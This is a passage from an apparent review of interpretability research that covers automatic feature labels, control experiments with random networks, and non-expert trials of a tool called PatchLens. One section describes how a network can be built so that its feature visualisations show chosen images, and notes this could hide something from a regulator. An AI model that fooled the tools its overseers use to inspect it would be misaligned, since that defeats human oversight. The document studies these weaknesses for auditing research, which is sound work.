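Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Precision is 50%, because half of what the label covers leaves the neuron inactive. But the GPT-4 score used only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. The strongest all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt containing "2001" can expose the error. If a share *p* of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of drawing at least one is

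1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

With one excerpt in a thousand, that is 0.5%, so the label looks perfect 99.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues' test finds the mistake because GPT-3.5 uses the label to write a sentence about 2001.

### Plain words and exact words

Some labels can't be tested properly because it's unclear what they cover. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could mean toppings, all Italian food or both. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves open whether 2003 counts. Over 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues remark that explanations "often need their own explanations", and point out that people can ask each other what they mean but can't get such clarification for an automatic label.

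One remedy would be to write labels in a restricted form of English with fixed meanings. Huang and colleagues think people would need special training to read such labels. They suggest that, in that case, researchers might do better to use an existing exact language, such as a programming language. Most people who can read the current labels would not be able to read labels written that way.

But vagueness isn't the main reason the labels failed. The researchers had removed ambiguous sentences from the tests, and it is clear that Thursday is a day of the week. Many labels could be more accurate without being harder to read.

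### Labels taken as causes

People who see a neuron labelled "years" will probably assume the model uses it to work with years. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption with activation patching. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer "2024". If the neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

They ran experiments of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, concepts that covered about 80,000 of the labels. For each task, they chose a share of the neurons in one of three ways and copied all of their activations at once:

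- at random;
- by GPT-4's labels and scores;
- by how well each neuron's activity distinguished the relevant words from others in the test sentences.

Editing the neurons chosen by their activity changed the answer as expected far more often than editing the others. Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks. They did better only for numbers, and still much worse than those chosen by activity. The labels were therefore almost no help in deciding which neurons to edit.

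This may be partly because neurons are poor units of analysis. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, and even in the first layer the effect was spread over hundreds of neurons. SAE features are supposed to be better units, so they need separate tests.

### Clear features with gaps

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied whether a feature responds reliably to texts like its own examples, which they call **sensitivity**. Sensitivity measures much the same kind of failure as precision does in the coffee example, when the feature is inactive on text about coffee, but it doesn't use a label.

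For each feature, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activate the feature and asked it to write ten new texts of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate the feature. The researchers drew 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 of these were suitable for the test.

Most features did well. The 1,347 clearest-looking features scored at least 0.9 on the *SAEBench* test, which means at most one mistake in 14. But 82 of these, about 6%, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, so they were inactive at least half the time on text that closely resembles their examples. For 23 of the 82, sensitivity was 0.2 or less.

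To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written bad imitations, the researchers had people compare new texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. The annotators, who included at least one of the researchers, rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Only 1 of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

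A label may describe a feature's examples perfectly and still mislead, because the feature does not activate on some similar text. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" has a sensitivity of 0.5, it will fail to activate on about half of the requests that closely resemble its examples, and a better label would not raise its sensitivity.

One known cause is *absorption*, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. An SAE might have a feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Training penalises the use of many features at once, so the SAE can activate only the algebra feature on algebra texts and include the general mathematical content in that feature's direction. The mathematics feature is then inactive on algebra, which readers would not guess from its examples. Larger SAEs have more room for such specialised features, which may help explain why average sensitivity fell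 from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

The 6% applies only to the features left after Tian and colleagues removed 79% of their sample. They excluded rare features and those that often stopped responding once the excerpts were shortened, which they think may favour simpler features.

In early trials, they also added automatically generated labels to the examples in GPT-4.1-mini's prompt, and the new texts it wrote became less likely to activate the feature. They thought some of the labels were too general.

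### The coffee feature and the coffin

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) closely examined individual labels in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. Other researchers had already published an SAE with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels.

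Some labels fit their features well. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and it was more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Ronge and colleagues also tried **steering**, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with "a margarita", but it wrote about coffee when they strengthened the coffee feature. Labels for sadness and for phrases like "would have" passed similar tests.

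The feature in the paper's title is in layer 29 and is labelled "references to coffee". It responds to the letters "coff", so it is active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". The researchers weakened it while the model continued a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The original model wrote "coffin", but the altered one used words like "casket" instead. A feature labelled as being about Morocco similarly responds to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".

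These mistakes don't reveal any concept beyond human understanding. "Words containing 'coff'" is plain English, and anyone who saw the word "coffin" among the examples could have suggested it. The examples given to the labelling model probably didn't include it, because people write about coffee far more often than about coffins. For the same reason, the mistake may barely affect a score. If 95 of every 100 snippets that activate the feature are about coffee, the label "coffee" has a recall of 95%, even though it is wrong about what the feature detects.

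Labels also distinguish poorly between similar features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that should suit it best, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the cafés. If the labels distinguished the features well, each list should have activated its own feature the most, but by the paper's figures only two of the five lists did. Across all the layers, the researchers found more than 150 features with labels mentioning coffee. Three of them had identical labels but behaved differently.

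One label described its feature very poorly. It mentioned "climate change and its impacts", but the feature was active on nearly 97% of all tokens.

Steering sometimes failed as well. The model normally completed "My favorite sport is" with "baseball". Slightly strengthening a tennis feature made it write about soccer and basketball, and it wrote about tennis only when the feature was strengthened further. Strengthening a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird.

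These results are weaker evidence against the labels than the coffin example is. The paper prints one continuation per setting, generated with a fixed random seed. Even a small change inside the model can turn "baseball" into "soccer", so testing whether tennis had become more likely would require comparing many continuations.

Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources to study a representative sample, so nobody can use their cases to estimate how many labels are wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use features for safety. This seems right if a safety system depends on a particular label. They also recommend that researchers focus less on what features represent and more on whether changing them has predictable effects, much as regulators may approve a drug without knowing everything it does in the body.

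### Scores without labels

A bad score can mean either that the feature is obscure or that its label is poor. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by leaving out the label. They also question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits in a few words. They consider it enough that a person can intuitively distinguish text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

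In their **intruder test**, a person sees five short excerpts with some tokens highlighted and has to pick the odd one out. Four excerpts activate the feature, and their highlights show where. The fifth activates other features but not this one, and its highlights are on random tokens. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2, another very small language model. They were right 65% of the time. With the correction for guessing used for the vision experiments, this becomes

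*k* = (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.56

They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the features, and less than 30% of the time for one in seven. The researchers conclude that other examples are enough to judge whether an excerpt activates a feature, without an explanation in words.

The result is promising, but the raters had designed the test. The random highlights may also make the intruder easy to spot. If the highlighted words are "of" and "Tuesday", a person may notice that they look arbitrary without knowing what the other four excerpts have in common. The test doesn't seem to require technical knowledge, though, so lay people could easily take it.

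Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the same test correlated with human accuracy at 0.84 across features, although humans usually scored higher. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring, because it suggests that language models taking the test aren't relying on complicated patterns that people can't see.

They also tried a method that needs less computation, in which a small program measures how similar whole excerpts are. Its scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.48, against 0.80 for the comparable program on single vision units. Overall similarity therefore seems to explain less of what people do with text than with images, perhaps because a feature may depend on one word in an otherwise ordinary sentence. The program also probably couldn't use the highlights, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

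A score without a label can help researchers choose between SAEs, but it doesn't give outsiders a description to read. If a feature does well on the intruder test, researchers could publish the excerpts instead of a label.

### What a short label leaves out

Most labels are based on a feature's strongest examples, and weaker examples may look different. Paulo and Belrose drew the four matching excerpts for each trial from the same tenth of the feature's activations. Their accuracy was 78% when they used the strongest tenth, compared with 65% overall. They also had a language model look for one weakly activating excerpt among four strongly activating ones, and it succeeded 51% of the time. If strong and weak activations meant the same thing, it should have succeeded only about 20% of the time. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that labels scored significantly better when the labelling model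 saw examples from the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest.

Labels also tend to omit the context a feature depends on. One of the five coffee features in layer 18 has the label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". Ronge and colleagues found that the feature is inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" or "drank", even if the next word is "poison". Another feature is active on "Africa" near a mention of coffee but not near a mention of zebras. As Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out, activations show where a feature responds but not always which earlier words caused the response. A labelling model that can't find the cause may produce a label like "variety of words on variety of topics".

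Labels usually omit a feature's effect on the output. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The label "full stops" is right in both cases. How strongly a feature activates isn't a good guide to its importance either. Ronge and colleagues cite an earlier result from Anthropic in which activation strength predicted the effect of switching a feature off much less well than an estimate based on the feature's influence on the output.

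In an earlier paper, Paulo and Belrose replaced features' real activations with ones predicted from the features' labels. If the labels contained everything important about the features, the model would have worked almost as well as before, but the results were mostly negative. The predictions also depend on the model that reads the labels, but the results still suggest that a network relies on many details that a short phrase doesn't capture.

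### Labels as hypotheses

Defenders of automatic labels can reply that people should treat them only as hypotheses about what features represent, as researchers at Anthropic have suggested. Huang and colleagues agree that the GPT-4 labels can be useful for exploring ideas about a model. A researcher who wants to study how Llama handles coffee can't read about 32,768 features, but can search one layer's labels for "coffee" and test the five results. All the coffee features that Ronge and colleagues checked responded to at least one coffee term. Partly wrong labels are much more useful for this kind of search than no labels.

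Marks and colleagues give a more practical example of reading features first and testing afterwards. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so it could succeed by detecting gender. A person then looked at the features that most affected its decisions and judged which were irrelevant to profession, and the researchers switched those off. On balanced test data, accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of answers that matched the professor's or nurse's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Some of the person's judgements may have been wrong, but the test data didn't depend on them, so a serious mistake would probably have shown up as lower accuracy.

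The reply works less well when a search finds nothing. If an auditor looks for "deception" and no label contains it, a feature for deception may still exist with a bad label, or several features may each cover part of it. Even a correct label may belong to a feature that is inactive half the time. None of these would appear in the search results, so the auditor would have no candidates to test.

Whether readers can test a label also matters. Checking "references to coffee" takes little expertise if readers can type "coffin" into a text box and see whether the feature responds. Without such a box, whoever publishes the label could list some of its known failures beside it in a line or two.

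## Convincing readings that turn out to be wrong

A label can fit its feature well even if the network has learned nothing. So researchers run control experiments, in which they repeat the whole analysis in a case where there is nothing to find and check whether the results look just as good.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. In the standard analysis of the time, the signal in parts of the salmon's brain was significantly related to the photographs.

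The mistake was in the number of tests. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the software tests each one separately. If nothing is going on and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* independent tests is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 40% for 10 tests and over 99% for 100. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests.

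*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It uses "dead salmon" only for cases where researchers run a full analysis on a system that they know has no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. In one example, researchers gave random weights to BERT, a language model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Without a correction for the number of tests, they found statistically significant correlations between some of the main patterns in its activations and whether a review was positive.

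That is an easy case, because the correction would probably remove those correlations. Probes are harder to deal with. The researchers trained a probe on each layer of the real BERT to tell positive reviews from negative ones, then did the same for 100 copies with random weights. For each layer they calculated

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (100 + 1)

Every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. Anyone who compared the probes only with guessing would have concluded that BERT had learned about sentiment. BERT may have learned something about it, since its advantage over the random copies tended to grow in later layers, but the probes' accuracy was not good evidence that it had.

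### Labels for untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia, a family of openly available language models:

- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random ones of similar size, either including or excluding the token embeddings;
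- the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of the embedding every time a token appeared.

A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model tested, which had 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Only the version that received noise instead of text scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models.

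One published feature, from a model whose weights were all random, responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label describes people or entities with authority over something. Another, from a model before training, responds to "trainers". Its label mentions people who train others, but one of its top excerpts is about Asics running shoes.

Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found something the model learned. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

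### What a random network inherits

A random language model differs from a dead salmon in one important way, because the text it receives has real structure. Only a few of the thousands of possible words appear in any sentence, and each word has the same embedding wherever it appears. Suppose an activation is the sum of two such directions:

*h* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂

If a layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* of random numbers, the result is

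*Wh* = *z*₁(*Wd*₁) + *z*₂(*Wd*₂)

The multiplication changes the directions but not the amounts. An SAE could therefore still find a direction for "trainers", and that label would be true of the random network, but it would be wrong to conclude that training had produced the feature. Real layers do more than multiply, and Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random layers may also add structure of this kind. They leave open whether preserving the input's structure or adding to it matters more.

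When the fully trained model received noise, its features scored close to chance, while the features of a model with random weights scored well on real text. In this experiment, the scores depended much more on the structure of the input than on training.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate a feature. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the feature's total activation that fall on each token, the entropy is

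*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

A feature's entropy is 0 if it responds only to "trainers" and 3 if it responds equally to eight tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if the features were becoming more abstract. In the random models, it stayed lower. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature was learned, because the features of the model that received noise had it too. But some features of the trained model had both high entropy and labels that fitted well, which makes them better candidates for something learned.

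Another control keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers after them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied it to a small Pythia model, using probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and ended up clearly higher than that after the trained ones. So the trained layers add geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

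However, the embeddings are also learned during training, so the researchers need to report which weights they randomise. That choice determines whether the 45% counts as something the model learned or as part of its input.

### Half-random autoencoders

Researchers can also randomise the SAE and leave the language model alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with one part fixed at random values or kept close to them. In one version this was the set of directions, and in another it was the part that determines which texts activate each feature. The paper summarises the results as follows:

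| Test | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fit of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most surprising, since an intervention is supposed to be a stricter test than a label.

"Random" is a slight exaggeration, though. The version that matched normal SAEs on labels let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can be

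*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *r* is the random start and *u* is a direction at right angles to it that the SAE is free to learn. The learned part makes up 0.6², or 36%, of the squared length. This may help explain why these SAEs did so well when the completely random SAE that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues tested did little better than guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones an SAE found. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each accounted for 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

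Another check is to train the same SAE twice from different random starting points. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report in their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, that in earlier studies sometimes only 30% of features reappeared. They show that TopK SAEs can do much better, with an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features. Repeating the training can expose features that depend on the starting point, but it would not expose the "trainers" feature, which could reappear every time because the word is in the training text every time.

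### One neuron, several concepts

It may seem odd that a random direction in a trained model can have a convincing label. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, came across a likely reason before researchers used SAEs widely. They took one neuron in BERT's last layer, number 221, and looked at the sentences that activated it most in different text collections:

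- in questions from the website Quora, they asked what a song means;
- in passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date;
- in novels, someone took an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

Any one of these lists would have suggested a clear label. The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from the top of a neuron's list, the top of a random direction's list, or a random draw. Two people judged each set.

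| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron's list | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction's list | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were real, since people saw far fewer in random draws. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, and neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections.

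Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space of possible activations. Within a region, the sentences furthest in any direction will probably be a cluster of similar ones. Their shared pattern describes that cluster rather than the direction. The annotators' imagination also played a part, since one found 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56.

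The researchers did find some consistent patterns in BERT's neurons. They sorted each collection of sentences by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups, and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. By chance, the count would rise or fall steadily across the groups 1.7% of the time (2 of the 120 possible orders). For about 1.6% of the pairs of neurons and words, the count rose steadily in all four collections or fell steadily in all four, which would almost never happen by chance. The patterns involved common words such as "can" and "is", and a list of the ten sentences that most activate a neuron would be unlikely to reveal them.

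The experiment was small and mainly covered one layer of an old model, but its main recommendation, to check a label on a second collection of text, is easy to follow.

### Images made to mislead

Feature visualisations, the synthetic images used in some of the matching experiments, don't depend on a collection of photographs, but they can be manipulated. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that process photographs almost normally while producing whatever visualisations the researchers choose.

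Suppose unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to doughnuts. The researchers add a small classifier whose output *e* is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, then three more units:

*B* = max(0, *D* − *ke*)

*C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *e*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

A network can be altered so that a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but a program creating a visualisation of that unit draws a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of GoogLeNet, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they could make the visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*.

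A second method needs no classifier. The synthetic images used to visualise units activate them far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that become active only above the level photographs reach. In another network, this made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

A company could use such tricks to hide something from a regulator, though Geirhos and colleagues think this may rarely be plausible. Their findings about ordinary networks matter more. If a visualisation of a "cat" unit explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do. But they found that networks process visualisations largely along different paths from photographs.

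They also proved that no rule for inferring a unit's behaviour from its visualisation is reliable for every network, unless we already know a good deal about the network. Intuitively, this is because a visualisation shows only what a unit responds to most strongly. Two units may both respond most strongly to the same picture of a dog, even though one also responds to other dogs and the other to cars.

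The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but visualisations may still be informative about particular networks. In the matching task, they helped people choose between photographs from the extremes of the ranking but were almost no help with less extreme ones, which is the kind of failure the theorem allows.

### When experts disagree

Experts can also reach different conclusions about a network that has clearly learned its task. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two peer-reviewed papers with contradictory accounts of the same mechanism: *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai and colleagues, 2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2024).

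Both teams studied small networks trained to combine two rearrangements into one. For example, if the first moves the object in place 1 to place 3 and the second moves the object in place 3 to place 5, the combination moves the object in place 1 to place 5. Chughtai's team concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander's team concluded that it sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the object in place 1 to place 3.

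In 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues brought the two accounts together. According to Lan and colleagues, this showed that both were partly correct but had been impossible to compare directly because their experimental methods differed. The two descriptions are also more similar than they sound. A rearrangement can be written as a matrix with a 1 in column 1, row 3 exactly when it moves the object in place 1 to place 3, so that single entry shows whether the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset.

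Lan and colleagues warn that small choices of method can reverse a result. Suppose a model chooses between two answers. On a prompt where it gives the right answer a 99.9% probability, removing component X lowers that answer's score by 3, but its probability falls only to 98%. On a prompt where it gives the right answer a 50% probability, removing component Y lowers the score by only 1, but the probability falls to 27%. X therefore matters more than Y if researchers measure scores, but less if they measure probabilities.

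Two teams can find different circuits in the same network without either making a mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with two components, A and B, that both copy the input, and an output that is on if either of them is on. The network still works perfectly if one team switches off B or another switches off A, so the first team may report that A is the circuit and the second that B is. Turning on either component alone while the input is off also turns on the output, which shows that both are part of the mechanism.

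### Who can catch the mistake

Experts' choices helped produce most of these false readings. They chose the text collection that made neuron 221 look like a detector of questions about songs, and they judged a probe by comparing it with guessing. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who did the annotating themselves, saw patterns in random directions despite their training in the field.

But experts also discovered the mistakes, by running experiments that careful reading of the results could not have replaced. Someone without technical training could look at "Starkville" and "Tony Stark" and reject the label about authority, but they could not learn from the excerpts that the network's weights were random, or that a random network would have scored as well as a trained one.

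The result of a control is much easier to understand than the work behind it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random networks are enough for a basic test, because if the real network beats them all, *p* is 1/21, or just under 5%. A research team could report this in a sentence beside the finding. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines that include such checks, partly so that reviewers from outside the field know what to look for. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

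A non-expert who doesn't know how a probe works can still ask how well it does on a random network. The probes that seemed to find sentiment in BERT did not do significantly worse on a random network than on BERT itself.

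## Studies of non-experts using interpretability tools

In the experiments with photographs, lay people and experts did not differ significantly at matching images, but the experimenters had set up the task so that participants only had to click an answer. Someone using an interpretability tool also has to decide what to try and work out what the result means. The closest test of whether non-experts can do this involves PatchLens, which Lincroft and colleagues built so that people could use the logit lens and activation patching in a web browser without writing code.

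### From Rome to Paris

The main example is a patch between prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, run on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The user types "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" as one prompt and "The Colosseum is in the city of" as the other. PatchLens displays a grid for each prompt, with a row for every token and a column for every layer. Each cell shows the word that the logit lens ranks first for that token and layer. "Colosseum" takes up four rows because the model splits it into four tokens, the last of which is "um".

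1. The user clicks on the cell for "Tower" at layer 20. A list opens, with "France" in first place and "Paris" in third.
2. The user drags the cell onto the Colosseum grid and drops it on "um" in the same layer.
3. PatchLens runs the Colosseum prompt again with the copied activation, and displays the result as a third grid. Colours mark which cells changed.
4. The model's answer, which had been "Rome", is now "Paris".

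The user has carried out a causal experiment by dragging a word across the screen. Lincroft and colleagues say it supports a claim about only one layer, one token and one pair of prompts. The information may also be present elsewhere in the model, and the same cell may not matter for another pair of landmarks. Researchers would normally repeat the patch at many layers and tokens, with many prompts, before drawing a general conclusion.

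They also write that the tokens people read are the tokens they manipulate, which isn't quite right. The drag copies the whole activation, a list of 8,192 numbers, and the words in the cell only approximate it. In the example, the top word was "France", yet the answer became "Paris". A user might conclude that the model had identified the country and would later look up its capital. But the activation might instead have carried "Eiffel Tower", with "France" as a by-product, and the patch would give the same result in both cases.

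### Thirteen philosophy students

Before designing PatchLens, the team ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used the logit lens through a tutorial in Python, then explored questions of their own. Nine of the ten who completed this part found signs of potentially interesting behaviour.

One student was looking for gender stereotypes and wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the model produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". It takes no training to see why this is interesting, but the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". "Steward" is a man's job title, so it doesn't fit the pattern, but it could be the first token of "stewardess", which would. The logit lens can only show one token at a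 time. Someone would need to try other occupations, reverse the order of the pairs, and check how the model splits the words into tokens.

Most of the group similarly struggled to turn a question into a series of prompts that would answer it, although they could ask questions and write single prompts. One participant produced more graphs than they could look at. The display was also a problem, since ten of the 13 participants were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps, and several asked for a simpler token-by-token version.

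When the researchers asked the students for their opinion of the techniques, several declined to give one, or said they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the facilitators, not because of its output. This seems sensible because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't tell whether an interpretation is faithful by looking at it. But it means the students still depended on experts for the most important judgement, whether the interpretation was faithful, even though they could read every word on the screen.

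Some students, who had been the most confident at the start, became less confident that they could explain how language models produce text. Lincroft and colleagues think these students were correcting an overestimate, because their observations were competent. That may be true, but people who start near the top of a scale also have more room to go down than up.

The first complete version of PatchLens replaced the code with the grid, and the team tested it on ten other philosophy students. The students could use the interface only with outside guidance. Nine of them rated its usability, and their average score was 51.9 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68. The team then moved much of the guidance into the tool.

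### The trial with 61 non-experts

For the main trial, the team recruited people online who had no formal background in AI but were at least moderately interested in how it works. The final analysis included 61 people, 32 randomly assigned to a guided PatchLens lesson and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool.

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an interactive diagram of a small version of GPT-2. Users can follow tokens through the model's components, open a component to see the arithmetic, enter their own text, and change settings such as how randomly the model picks its next word. The tool explains how this kind of network is built, whereas PatchLens shows how a model reached a particular prediction.

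Transformer Explainer is a demanding comparison because it had already done well in its own trial. Non-experts who studied with it answered 73.3% of a seven-question quiz correctly, significantly more than people who had read a blog post or watched a series of videos. But one question asked what "Query, Key, and Value" do in attention, and another asked why a model needs an "MLP", so a good score partly reflects how well people had learned the field's vocabulary.

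Lincroft and colleagues tested knowledge with 13 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers, and also asked people about their experience:

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Complained of jargon or missing background knowledge | about 10% | 45% |
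| Had trouble operating the interface | about 35% | 10% |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |

PatchLens users did worse than Transformer Explainer users on knowledge by 1.22 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 questions worse to 0.34 better. A study of this size could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.2 questions. Transformer Explainer may well have taught people more, but the trial doesn't establish that or show that the tools are equally good. PatchLens users are unlikely to have done better by more than about a third of a question.

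The comparison is also harder to interpret because the Transformer Explainer group was more interested in AI from the beginning. The difference shrinks to −0.54 if the analysis includes six people whom the researchers had excluded, mostly for irregular survey submissions. Both groups scored above the 3.25 correct answers expected from guessing, so they knew something by the end. But nobody took the test beforehand, and 52 of the 61 participants already used generative AI several times a week, so we can't tell how much they learned from either tool.

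The two groups differed much more clearly in the prompts they wrote. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, and Transformer Explainer users wrote one. This is partly because PatchLens displays nothing until someone enters a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. Nine Transformer Explainer users never ran a prompt.

Lincroft and colleagues' conclusion that PatchLens users attributed their difficulty to the interface rather than the material is only partly convincing. The most common complaint in the PatchLens group was about understanding what the rows, layers, cells, tokens or values meant, which 38% of its users mentioned, compared with 24% in the other group. Someone who doesn't know what a layer is will have trouble reading a grid with a column for each one, and this trouble comes as much from a gap in their knowledge of the model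 as from a fault in the interface. Removing the technical terms may have moved some of the difficulty from the text to the display. The percentages also depend on how two researchers categorized short written answers, and the researchers' agreement was below the usual standard until they had discussed their differences.

### The question about weights

One of the 13 questions was what changes inside a chatbot's model when a user gives it three film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and then asks it to classify a new one. The correct answer was that the model takes the labelled reviews as part of its input and its weights do not change.

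One test question has answer choices that refer to weights, which Transformer Explainer mentions but the guided PatchLens lesson does not. The PatchLens lesson teaches people how examples in a prompt work by having them add some and watch the prediction change. The researchers noticed the problem only afterwards, and report the result with and without the question. They say all four answer choices refer to weights, but only three do in the printed test.

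Without this question, the difference between the groups falls from 1.22 to 0.91. The question alone therefore accounts for

1.22 − 0.91 = 0.31

which means that the share of correct answers was 31 percentage points lower in the PatchLens group. On the other 12 questions, the average gap was 0.91 ÷ 12, or about 8 points.

Lincroft and colleagues suggest that PatchLens users may have understood the idea without recognising it in these words. But the users may not have understood it. Someone who has just watched a model pick up a pattern from three examples may reasonably think it has learned something lasting. To see why it hasn't, they need some concept, whatever they call it, of what training changes and a prompt doesn't.

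Another question in the test, about how a chatbot "remembers" earlier conversations, requires nearly the same concept but doesn't use the word. The correct answer is that the app adds the old text to the input while the model stays the same. It is one of three questions about what the model takes as input, a topic that was not among those with the largest gaps. This is slight evidence that the word was the obstacle, but the paper doesn't give scores for single questions.

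Researchers could settle this by writing each question with and without the technical term and randomly assigning people to one version. If PatchLens users did well only on the plain version, they would have the concept but lack the word. If they did badly on both, the lesson would have failed to teach the concept. Without this comparison, a test meant to measure whether people understand the model can easily measure whether they know experts' vocabulary instead.

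### What the lesson supplied

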